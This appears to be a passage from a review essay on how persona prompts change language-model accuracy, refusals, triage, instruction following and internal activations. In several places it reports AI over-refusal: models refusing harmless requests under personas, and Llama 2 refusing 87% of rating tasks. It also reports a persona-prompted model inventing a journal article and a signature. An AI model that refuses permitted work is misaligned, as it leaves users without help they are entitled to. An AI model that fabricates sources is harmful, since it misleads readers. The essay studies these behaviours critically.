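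The explanation by training stage is plausible, but fitting it to these scores is easier than predicting them from it would have been. It treats maths as a pretraining skill and reasoning as a matter of format, which fits the fall in maths scores and the rise in reasoning scores. But STEM and humanities requests both call for factual explanation, and one score rose while the other fell. Someone who sorted the eight categories before seeing the results might well have sorted them differently. Hu and colleagues also examined only outputs, so the idea that a persona switches a model into an "instruction-following mode" remains a guess until someone measures it inside the model.

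The models were also small and already old when the paper appeared in March 2026. All except Mixtral have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues say that larger models remain untested. Some evidence suggests that size matters. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted individual neurons to give models personality traits such as extraversion, rather than expert roles. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect of these traits on reasoning tests peaked at 7 billion parameters and shrank almost to noise at 14 billion, while the effect on instruction following persisted. Longer personas do not always do more damage, since the full profiles that Kassis gave to the much newer Gemini 3.8 Flash made almost no difference to its accuracy.

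### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

The safety monitor persona produced the clearest gain in behavioural alignment. Hu and colleagues tested it on 79 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. The longest version of the persona raised the number of prompts the model refused from 42 (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%). The five-token version, "You are a safety monitor", raised it by seven, half as much.

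This result doesn't carry over to expert roles in general. The long persona includes an ordinary safety instruction, to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", alongside the job title. It gives no reason to expect that a surgeon or bridge engineer persona would refuse more. Each model also usually judged its own refusals, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. The reasoning-distilled models refused almost nothing with any persona, and Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation had erased their safety training. But the test cut off every response after 256 tokens, when a reasoning model may still be thinking.

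A bigger gap is that all three safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, used a test that also includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python script. They gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000. At the start of a conversation, the models answered more of the harmful requests and refused more of the harmless ones when they had a persona than when they didn't.

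The personas faded over conversations of more than 100 exchanges. Refusals of harmful requests rose towards the no-role baseline. In conversations about the character itself, refusals of harmless requests also rose. One model playing a sarcastic teenager refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, saying it was not a Disney character's personal assistant. The differences from the baseline were smaller in larger models but still present in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fictional characters are a poor stand-in for professions, so the study doesn't show how a cardiologist persona would behave. It does show that a persona can either weaken or strengthen refusals. It also counts against the idea that personas improve instruction following in general, since the characters did worse than the baseline on exact constraints. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* likewise treats strict instruction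 following as something a persona may weaken.

The choice of model may matter more than the persona. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured unnecessary refusals in 16 open models under 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B never refused. Personas increased refusals on average, but newer versions of Llama and Qwen almost never refused under any persona. Gemma 2, however, refused more than the first Gemma models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas because it tested too few models and tasks.

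### Emergency and routine triage

*The Persona Paradox* tests five medical language models on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Four are from the HuatuoGPT-o1 series (7 to 72 billion parameters), and the fifth is Google's MedGemma-27B. For each case, the models chose whether the patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The emergency cases came from 1,466 patients at one American emergency department, all with a suspected stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. Another 201 cases described symptoms that called for routine care.

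Each persona was a single sentence in the system prompt, "You are a" followed by a role. The medical roles were emergency physician and emergency nurse, and the comparisons were a helpful assistant and no persona. On the emergency cases, the medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points. On the routine cases, they often lowered it by about 10 points. The paper's abstract describes the gain and the loss as comparable, but in its detailed results the loss is roughly half the gain.

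The emergency roles may simply have made the models readier to call any case an emergency, without bringing out emergency expertise. The medical roles raised the share of "emergency" answers across all cases, by as much as 21 percentage points in the smallest HuatuoGPT model. That answer is usually right for patients with a suspected stroke and usually wrong for routine cases, so this shift alone would raise accuracy on the first group and lower it on the second. To show better judgement, a role would have to improve accuracy on emergencies without reducing it on routine cases.

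Models may already lean towards recommending unnecessary care before anyone assigns them a role. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including MedGemma-27B, with practising physicians and found that most of them recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. An emergency role would push a model with this tendency further towards the same mistake. In the same study, GPT-4o's triage accuracy fell by 10 points when patients described the same problem in more emotional or colloquial language. Medical roles reduced accuracy on routine cases by about as much.

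*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. The researchers measured the mismatch by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size:

calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Medical roles reduced this error by up to about 20 points on emergency cases and increased it on routine ones. These changes may simply reflect the changes in accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer but right only 60% of the time, giving an error of 30 points. If a role raises its accuracy to 80% without changing its confidence, the error falls to 10 points, even though the model's confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

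The researchers also tried to adjust the emergency physician's attitude to risk by making it "bold" or "cautious". In HuatuoGPT-72B, the cautious physician called more cases emergencies than the bold one, as one would expect (72% against 69%), but in MedGemma it called fewer (85% against 87%). In some models, both adjectives raised the share slightly above that of the plain physician. These differences are small, but a hospital couldn't rely on adding "cautious" to a prompt to make a model more cautious.

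### What clinicians made of the answers

For open-ended advice, *The Persona Paradox* used 466 patient questions designed to provoke unsafe answers. Three LLM judges ranked the responses and, on average, put the medical roles above the others for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. But the judges rarely agreed on individual cases, and two of them were also among the models being tested. Some results went against the average. For example, in the category that tests whether a model practises medicine without a licence, the judges rated HuatuoGPT-70B safer and more helpful with no persona than as an emergency physician. Telling a model it is a doctor may encourage it to act like one when it shouldn't.

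Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, then compared pairs of answers without knowing which persona had produced them. When they were at least 50% confident in a judgement about safety, they preferred the medical persona's answer 77.5% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), calculated from only 16 responses. The clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements about the quality of the reasoning behind triage decisions, so the researchers could not calculate agreement on those.

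The paper treats the clinicians' preferences as support for the LLM judges on safety, but the design makes this doubtful. The researchers picked 50 safety cases on which all three LLM judges agreed, 25 favouring a medical role and 25 a non-medical one. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would have chosen the medical role in half the cases. If their confident answers were spread evenly over the two groups, their 77.5% preference for the medical role means that they disagreed with the judges at least a quarter of the time. They seem to have liked the medical answers more than the LLM judges did, which supports using medical roles but casts doubt on the judging method.

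### How the mix of cases changes the result

When a role helps with some cases and hurts with others, its overall effect depends on how many of each there are. In an example with invented but similar figures, an emergency role raises the share of correct calls from 60% to 80% on emergencies and lowers it from 80% to 70% on routine cases.

| Cases | Correct without the role | Correct with the role | Accuracy |
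|---|---|---|---|
| 100 emergencies, 100 routine | 60 + 80 = 140 | 80 + 70 = 150 | 70% → 75% |
| 20 emergencies, 180 routine | 12 + 144 = 156 | 16 + 126 = 142 | 78% → 71% |

The role behaves identically in both rows. A test with equal numbers would recommend it, and a telephone advice line where one caller in ten has an emergency would become less accurate by using it. If p is the share of emergencies, the change in accuracy is

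0.20 × p − 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.30 × p − 0.10

which is positive only when more than a third of the cases are emergencies. In *The Persona Paradox* itself, 88% of the triage cases came from the emergency department, so a simple average over all of them would say very little about a family doctor's surgery.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, which is rarely right in medicine. On the advice line, the model with the role catches four more emergencies but gets 18 more routine cases wrong, or 4.5 extra mistakes for each additional emergency caught. Many doctors would accept that if the mistakes were unnecessary trips to hospital, because a missed stroke can do permanent harm, but they might not if the hospital were already full. Deciding whether to use the role therefore requires more than a single accuracy figure. It requires the error counts for each kind of case and a judgment about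 how much harm each error does.

### Choosing a role for each request

If the effect depends on the request, a system could choose a role for each request, but it also needs the option of using no role. When Hu and colleagues gave each category its matched expert, the combined score over chat, MMLU and safety rose slightly for Qwen, from 71.8 to 72.2 out of 100, but fell for Llama (67.5 to 64.6) and Mistral (79.9 to 71.4).

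They built this option into a method called PRISM, which trains the model on its own answers and so needs no outside data. It has five stages:

1. The model writes requests that each of the twelve personas ought to be good at.
2. It answers every request twice, once with the persona and once without.
3. It compares the two answers as its own judge, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona's answer wins only if the model picks it both times.
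4. A small additional network, the gate, learns from these results to predict whether a persona would help with a given request.
5. An adapter, which is a small set of extra weights attached to the model, learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

When a new request x arrives, the gate reads the model's internal representation of it after the first layer, h(x), and computes

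R(x) = σ(W × h(x))

where W stands for the gate's learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If R(x) is at least 0.5, the adapter switches on. Otherwise the original model answers unchanged.

The double comparison in the third stage replaced an earlier method in which the model graded each answer separately. Those grades tended to reward length, which made them a poor guide to when a persona is useful. Mistral rated its answers as a mathematician higher in 68 of 100 cases, although the independent judge found that this persona had cut its maths score from 9.05 to 6.10.

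PRISM raised the combined score to 73.5 for Qwen, 70.3 for Llama and 81.5 for Mistral. It barely changed MMLU accuracy, largely because of its gate. With the adapter always on, Qwen's MMLU accuracy fell from 71.7% to 67.4%. The gate sent only about 6% of MMLU questions to the adapter, compared with roughly three quarters of the harmful requests. The tradeoff was a smaller safety gain. Qwen refused 63.7% of harmful requests with PRISM, up from 60.3% but below the 67.3% it reached with the safety monitor in its prompt. Llama's refusals didn't change.

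It's less clear that personas made PRISM work. The adapter trains on answers that won a comparison, and training a model on the better of two answers may improve it whether or not a persona produced that answer. Hu and colleagues did not train an adapter on the better of two plain answers, which would have settled the question. The gate was right only 68.8% of the time, on a set where always choosing "no persona" would have been right 53% of the time. For the two reasoning-distilled models, it sent more than 97% of requests to the original model, so PRISM changed very little. Since the method adds weights to a model, people who use a closed model through a chat window can't apply it.

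Chen and colleagues tried a lighter approach with their personality traits. For each new question, their system finds the most similar old question and recommends every trait setting that solved it. They report large gains, for example from 54% to 79% on a test of multi-step reasoning. However, they count a question as solved if any recommended setting solves it, while a real user would have to pick one without knowing the answer. Even with that advantage, the system did worse than a single fixed setting on arithmetic and on one other reasoning test.

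A product that can only change its prompt could still choose a role to suit each request. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* tests this with 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles. One version picks the role whose description is closest in meaning to the question. A better version has a second model choose from a shortlist of roles, and an LLM judge gave its answers an average of 4.38 out of 5, about the same as the 4.39 for answers with no role. This version scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44).

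This suggests using a role for advice and none for explanations. On the paper's own figures, that rule would give an average of about 4.41 on a five-point scale, 0.02 points higher than never using a role. The gain would probably be smaller on new questions, because the rule comes from the same results used to evaluate it.

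## Measurements inside the model

A mathematician persona could raise a maths score because the model imitates a mathematician, because the word "mathematician" prompts step-by-step working, or because any extra sentence would have had the same effect. Test scores alone are rarely enough to tell these explanations apart. Researchers can learn more by measuring the numbers the model computes while it answers, and more still by changing those numbers and checking whether the answer changes.

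### Three explanations

The character explanation starts with pretraining. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model trained to continue text will follow the description of a speaker with whatever such a speaker would plausibly say. The model produces a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one, and "You are a bridge engineer" fits many engineers, including bad ones. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to chatbots. In their account, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains.

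The habit explanation is that words such as "teacher" may make certain learned behaviours more likely, such as working in steps, writing in a report format or refusing a request. This could happen without the model representing a character. Hu and colleagues' training-stage account is one version of this explanation.

On the extra-text explanation, the profession is irrelevant, and a longer prompt of any kind changes how long and how carefully the model works.

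| Explanation | Mismatched role | Longer persona | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Lower scores, because a pastry chef knows little about bridges | A more definite character, which helps if the details fit the task | A more convincing character, including more convincing ignorance |
| Habit | Helps whenever the role's habits suit the task | A stronger push towards the same habits | Smaller gains where the model already has the habit |
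| Extra text | As good as a matched role of equal length | A larger effect, whatever the words say | Smaller gains, because the model already works carefully |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and the answer-key tests give each some support. For example, the toddler persona lowered o4-mini's accuracy, which fits the character explanation. But Kassis's mismatched profiles did about as well as matched ones, which counts against it.

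### How to find a direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. The list marks a point in a space with many dimensions, just as two numbers can mark a point on a map. A direction in that space may correspond to a trait.

To find one, researchers collect two groups of answers from the model, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. They average the activations in each group and subtract:

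v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

If the averages were (5, 2) and (3, 2), v would be (2, 0), so the trait corresponds to an increase in the first number. Runjin Chen and others automated this procedure in 2025 under the name *persona vectors*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a written description of the trait.

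A researcher can use such a vector to monitor a model, by checking how far its activations lie along v during a conversation. This evidence is correlational, since a direction can accompany a behaviour without causing it. Steering gives causal evidence. The researcher adds the vector to the activations h while the model writes,

h′ = h + α × v

where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the trait. If the output changes although the prompt is the same, the added vector caused the change. A random vector of equal size makes a good control, because any large disturbance might alter the output.

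### Where professional roles lie

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles, from engineer to ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role. An LLM judge removed the answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the model's activations for the rest. They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

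In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator, reviewer, analyst and consultant. The default assistant was about 3% of the full range from the professional end. Asking for a consultant therefore moves the model only a short way along this axis, which may be one reason professional roles so rarely change accuracy. This explanation is an inference, because Lu and colleagues didn't compare the roles' accuracy. The directions that separate roles also account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, so knowledge about bridges could easily lie in the remainder.

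Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested 50 roles near the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. The models normally adopted these roles while still describing themselves as AI, but they took them on more completely when steered away from the assistant end. Qwen, prompted as an economist, stopped naming Alibaba as its developer and said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models often produced mystical prose. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious persona, which succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering.

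Lu and colleagues also steered two models that had only been pretrained. Steering towards the assistant end made these models describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and similar helpers. This supports Marks and colleagues' claim that developers build the Assistant largely out of human characters the model learned in pretraining.

Other results in the paper are only correlational. The further a role prompt moved Qwen from the assistant end, the more often the model answered a harmful question on the next turn, but the correlation was moderate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the character evidently matters as well as its distance from the default.

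### Directions for particular jobs

A single axis can't show whether a model represents a lawyer differently from a law professor. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tested this with six occupational roles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered the same questions in every role, so that differences in subject matter wouldn't be mistaken for differences in role. The researchers computed a vector for each role 30 times, and every vector was closest to the average for its own role. Even the vectors for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law pointed about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama.

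Adding a role's vector to Qwen, with no role in the prompt, raised the share of answers fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%. A random vector made no detectable difference. In Llama, the vectors were just as stable, but the largest rise was 7 points, and it occurred only when the model always selected the most likely token. A model can therefore represent a role clearly in a direction that has little effect on its output. Ordinary prompting was at least as effective as adding the vector. On questions from the role's field, Qwen was fully in role 80.0% of the time with the prompt and 55.6% with the vector.

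These scores come from an LLM judge and measure only how well an answer expresses a role. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025) measured correctness, using vectors for 29 roles and 2,457 MMLU questions. The mathematician vector raised Qwen-7B's maths accuracy from 24% to 30%, but this gain may not reflect mathematical expertise, because the electronics technician vector raised accuracy by the same amount and the chemist vector by nearly as much. The starting score was also no better than guessing among four options.

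Potertì and colleagues used the test questions to choose the best layer and token position for each vector, so some of the gains must be due to chance. When a language model checked how the helpful vectors changed the text, it identified the intended role in only 16% of cases. The effects of removing a vector were not specific to its role either, since deleting the "dentist" direction lowered politics scores more than medicine scores. The experiment shows that changing activations can change accuracy, but it gives little evidence that the professions are responsible.

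### Saying and representing

When a model plays a character, its answers might change while its internal representation of the facts stays the same. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of historical figures such as Darwin, and of generic characters from the same periods. With a persona in the system prompt, the model answered every question about its identity in character.

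The probe's readings changed much less. Claims that Darwin's contemporaries accepted, such as the existence of an aether that carries light, still registered largely as false. They registered as less false than other false claims on the same topics, so the persona had some internal effect. A kind of training that makes models broadly malicious shifted the readings considerably more.

This evidence is correlational, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether it is true. Darwin is also a special case, because playing him well requires saying false things. But if the result carries over to a cardiologist persona, the role would mostly change what the model writes and leave its medical knowledge intact, as the answer-key tests suggest.

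### Taking away the extra text

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, changed a single word describing the model, such as "good" or "bad" before "student", and kept the prompt's length constant. In Llama 3.2 1B, negative words lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones.

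They then traced the effect by activation patching. They picked questions that the model answered correctly under one persona and wrongly under another, reran them under the second persona, and copied in the activations of one component from the first run. The early layers and a group of middle attention layers, which move information between tokens, contributed most to restoring the correct answer. In the first layer, copying only the activations at the changed word worked almost as well as copying all of them. The early layers seem to build a representation of the persona word, which the middle layers then seem to carry to the answer.

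This evidence is causal because the researchers altered one component at a time, and extra text can't explain a difference between two prompts of equal length. But the effect is tiny, the model is very small, and the personas were kinds of student rather than professions.

In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to have a recognisable meaning. Prompts that cast the model as a maths teacher switched on features for mathematics, tutoring and problem solving, while quiz contestant prompts switched on features for quizzes and for thinking. They then combined the 15 features that responded most into a vector and added it while the model answered questions without any role text.

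Accuracy rose in 25 of 27 combinations of model, test and number of worked examples. The role prompts themselves raised it in only 12, even though Wang and colleagues counted the best of five wordings each time. This is some of the better evidence for the habit explanation, because features for teaching and problem solving seemed to help without a prompt assigning a role. Lower-ranked features generally helped less, so the choice of features mattered.

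Many of the gains were very small. With four worked examples, Gemma 2 9B improved by less than one point on every test. The larger gains came without examples, where the researchers cut off every answer at 150 tokens. The vector could have raised those scores by making answers shorter, without improving the reasoning. It also helped much less than a role prompt on one set of arithmetic problems, where the teacher prompt raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 37.5% to 75.3% and the vector raised it only to 45.1%.

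### Stronger models and other languages

In *Cognitive Enhancement*'s version of the character explanation, a role helps only if the model correctly represents the expert and the expert's field, so stronger models should gain more. Zhuang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on MMLU and on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version with 30 subjects. The role was one sentence naming the question's subject, and the models had to reply with a single letter.

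On MMLU-Redux, the role changed Qwen3's accuracy by −0.2 points at 4 billion parameters, +0.3 at 8 billion, +1.2 at 14 billion and +1.8 at 32 billion. Llama lost 1.5 points and Mistral, the weakest of the six models, gained 0.9, so the upward trend is clear only within Qwen3. It doesn't seem to continue indefinitely, given Kassis's results with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Zhuang and colleagues also wrote the role in eight languages while keeping the questions in English. All four Qwen3 models got their lowest role-play scores on both tests when the role was in Chinese, although their training included a great deal of Chinese. With the role in Khmer, Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell to 24.9%, about the level of guessing, compared with 52.4% in English. The expert was the same in every language, so the character described can't alone explain these differences. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that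 mixing two languages in one prompt may hurt performance whatever the text says.

The researchers measured how uncertain the model was about the next token at each layer, with and without the role. The role made this uncertainty fluctuate in the later layers of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, but it stayed steady in the 14-billion-parameter model. They also plotted Qwen3-8B's activations for three subjects. The role shifted the activations a long way, in different directions, for the subject it helped most and the subject it hurt most. It hardly shifted them for the third subject, whose score didn't change.

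This evidence is correlational. The researchers picked the three subjects by their scores, and they had no measure of how well a model represents an expert that was independent of the results they wanted to explain. The 8-billion-parameter model also fits the explanation less well, because its uncertainty fluctuated without any overall loss of accuracy.

A test of longer personas has a similar weakness. Zhuang and colleagues wrote longer personas for seven subjects in which the short persona had lowered Qwen3-4B's score. The loss in anatomy shrank from 9 points to 4, and a 5-point loss in business ethics became a 2-point gain. But subjects chosen for their bad results will tend to look better with almost any new prompt.

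The proposed method, Mixed-Language Concatenate Prediction, puts the same role into one prompt in several languages. The control repeats the role in a single language, and its reported score is from whichever language did best. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent.

| Model | No role | Role in English | Role in several languages | Role repeated in one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 | 77.9 |
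| Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 78.2 | 84.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2 | 82.4 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.1 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 58.9 | 59.2 | 57.6 |

The gains for Qwen3 are much larger than those from an ordinary role, but it's doubtful that they come from a better grasp of the expert. Simple repetition produced much of the gain on MMLU, and on MMLU-Redux it came within 0.3 points of the mixed-language prompt in every Qwen3 model, as the extra-text explanation predicts. The method draws on earlier work which found that repeating a prompt helps models that answer without reasoning first. The study had no control that used a neutral instruction, such as "Answer the following question", in the same languages, which would have shown whether the expert contributed anything.

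## Paired comparisons of open-ended answers

Researchers test whether a role makes a treatment plan more thorough or an explanation harder to follow by giving a model the same open-ended task with and without the role and scoring several qualities of the answers separately. Two large studies from 2026 did this, and both found that expert roles added specialist detail to the answers. In one study the models also became much worse at following exact instructions, and in the other the answers became less clear.

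### Building pairs from real requests

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, selected real chatbot conversations from two public collections, ShareGPT90K and WildChat, in which the user had assigned a role and then asked for a piece of work. They rewrote each request in two versions, one with the role and one without, keeping the task, language and length the same. They dropped requests that depended on the role or still hinted at it after rewriting. The main analysis uses about 1,340 pairs for each of eight models.

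Both versions of a request also contained the same one to three constraints, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase. A program checked these, so this measure doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. An answer passed only if it met all of its constraints.

For the other qualities, a language model read the version without the role and wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions about each quality. An LLM judge, Qwen3.5-397B, then applied the same questions to both answers. If an answer passes a share p of the questions, its score is

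score = 1 + 4p

so the scale runs from 1 to 5. *Expert depth* covers priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. *Completeness* means that a plan, table or program is usable and has no missing parts. The judge also scored factual correctness, consistency across the conversation, and whether the answer avoided *unsupported specifics*, which are statistics, citations, names and similar details with no basis in the conversation. The questions never mention the role, so an answer can't gain points just by sounding like a data scientist.

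A simulated user continued each conversation for up to five exchanges. The two versions could diverge after the first exchange, so later differences are not purely effects of the role. The simulated user was also told the role in both versions, so the role may have influenced the plain conversations too.

### More depth, less obedience

The table shows each model's results without and then with a role. The last two columns give the change on the five-point scale, and a negative value in the last column means more unsupported specifics.

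| Model | All constraints met (%) | Expert depth | Completeness | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9 → 52.4 | 2.56 → 3.55 | +0.69 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3 → 53.4 | 2.84 → 3.76 | +0.63 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3 → 53.2 | 2.93 → 3.91 | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5 → 55.6 | 3.24 → 4.20 | +0.80 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 → 58.3 | 3.45 → 3.83 | +0.51 | +0.05 |
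| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 → 60.1 | 3.28 → 3.80 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 → 58.9 | 1.99 → 2.04 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 → 58.0 | 3.26 → 3.25 | −0.24 | −0.05 |

For the largest Qwen model, the gain in depth means passing about 80% of the checklist questions instead of 56%. Ji and colleagues also give the changes as percentages of five. By that measure, depth rose by about 19 points in the Qwen models and 8 in GPT-5.4, but barely changed in Llama or Claude. Claude started at almost the same depth as the largest Qwen model, so room for improvement can't explain the difference between them. Size doesn't seem to explain it either, since the smallest Qwen model gained as much as the largest.

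In the paper's main example, a user wanted a framework, with Python code, for detecting, predicting and preventing sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic pipeline that trains a standard classifier to forecast risk and simulates treatments such as early antibiotics. With "as a data scientist" in the request, the answer was much more specific. It named a technique for data with few sepsis cases and another for showing doctors why the system flagged a patient. It also warned that large amounts of fluid, a standard sepsis treatment, can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

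The warning about fluids draws on intensive-care knowledge that few data scientists would have. That knowledge was evidently already in the model, and the role may simply have led it to include more of what it had learned in its answer. That would fit the answer-key results, in which the choice of profession made little difference.

The fall in instruction following was more consistent than any of the gains, ranging from 17 points in Claude to 30 in Llama. Compliance fell most for constraints that apply to the whole text, such as forbidden words and length limits, and less for titles and section labels. One user asked for a search pattern that would find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German text, and the prompt prohibited commas. The plain model returned only the pattern and passed. In the role of an analyst, the model added an introduction, an explanation and a note saying the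 pattern had no commas "as per your instruction", and this added text contained four commas.

This complicates the idea that personas improve behavioural alignment. An LLM judge may well prefer the analyst's fuller answer even though it contains a comma and the user asked for none, and the judged chat scores that Hu and colleagues used for PRISM would not necessarily reflect the error. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that fictional characters also met exact constraints less often than the no-role baseline, so the problem isn't confined to professional roles.

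Without a role, the eight models' pass rates ranged from 75% to 89%. With one, all of them scored between 52% and 60%, from a small Qwen model to GPT-5.4. Since such different models scored so similarly, the drop may be due partly to something in the rewritten requests that made the constraints harder to meet, as well as to the models' reactions to a role.

### Length and unsupported specifics

Answers with a role were longer, which makes the other scores harder to interpret because a longer answer can include both more expert points and more invented ones. Ji and colleagues sorted 321 responses in which the largest Qwen model had included unsupported specifics. About a third involved statistics, and a quarter involved named people, organisations or institutions.

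In one extreme case, the prompt asked for a detailed medical case study. The plain model refused, partly because the images it was supposed to cite didn't exist. With the "Medical Researcher" persona, the model wrote the study, including an invented journal article and the signature of an invented department head. The scores for depth and completeness both rose from 1 to 5, while the score for avoiding unsupported specifics fell from a perfect 5 to 2.6. A refusal can easily score well on that last measure because it gives the model little opportunity to make anything up.

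In all four Qwen models, the score for avoiding unsupported specifics fell by 7 to 8 percentage points between the first and second exchanges and did not recover, because the measure counts everything said so far. The judge could not look anything up, so a correct statistic without a source would also count against an answer, and a lower score does not necessarily mean more false claims.

To separate the effect of the role from that of length, the researchers analysed the Qwen models in two ways. They first kept only the pairs in which the answer with a role was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the plain one. They then used all the pairs to fit an equation of this form:

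score difference = a + b × log(length with role / length without role)

When both answers are equally long, the logarithm is zero, so a is the estimated effect of the role at equal length.

| Quality | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Estimate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Completeness | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

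More than half of the gains in depth and completeness disappeared, but the remaining gains were statistically significant. The increase in unsupported specifics disappeared entirely, apparently because the role adds them mainly by making the answer longer.

The unsupported specifics can still do harm, because the role caused the extra length and the user receives the whole answer. The unadjusted figure therefore better shows what happens when someone adds a role, while the adjusted one helps explain why. The adjustment is also imperfect, because tasks where both answers are equally long may differ from the rest. A more direct test would ask the plain model for a long, detailed answer. If that produced the same depth, the role would be unnecessary, but the study had no such condition.

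Length explains almost none of the loss in instruction following. Before adjusting for length, the odds of meeting a constraint were 0.124 times as high with a role as without one. After adjusting, they were 0.127 times as high.

### Depth and clarity

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a different trade-off. The 38 expert roles covered medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each of the 1,140 questions under four conditions: with no role, with a plain title such as "You are an expert economist", with a fuller role prompt chosen by closest match, and with a fuller role prompt that a second model chose from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the anonymised answers from 1 to 5 on each quality.

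| Condition | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| Plain expert title | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Closest role | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Role chosen from a shortlist | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The overall averages, which also include relevance and up-to-date information, differ by at most 0.04, although depth and clarity changed considerably. The shortlist method raised depth by 0.285 points and lowered clarity by 0.346. Leaving the other qualities aside, its roles benefit only readers who value a point of depth at least 1.2 times as much as a point of clarity. A specialist might value depth that much, but a patient reading about a new diagnosis probably wouldn't.

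How a role was chosen mattered less than whether one was used. Choosing from a shortlist did significantly better than taking the closest match, which was often a neighbouring specialty. The plain title had a milder trade-off, losing about 0.18 points of clarity for a similar gain in depth, with no change in accuracy.

The wording of the fuller prompts probably explains some of the loss of clarity. Xiao and colleagues designed them to elicit professional terminology and a specialist point of view, so the prompts encouraged some of the jargon that made the answers less clear. A role prompt with an added instruction to use plain language might keep more of the clarity, but they didn't test one.

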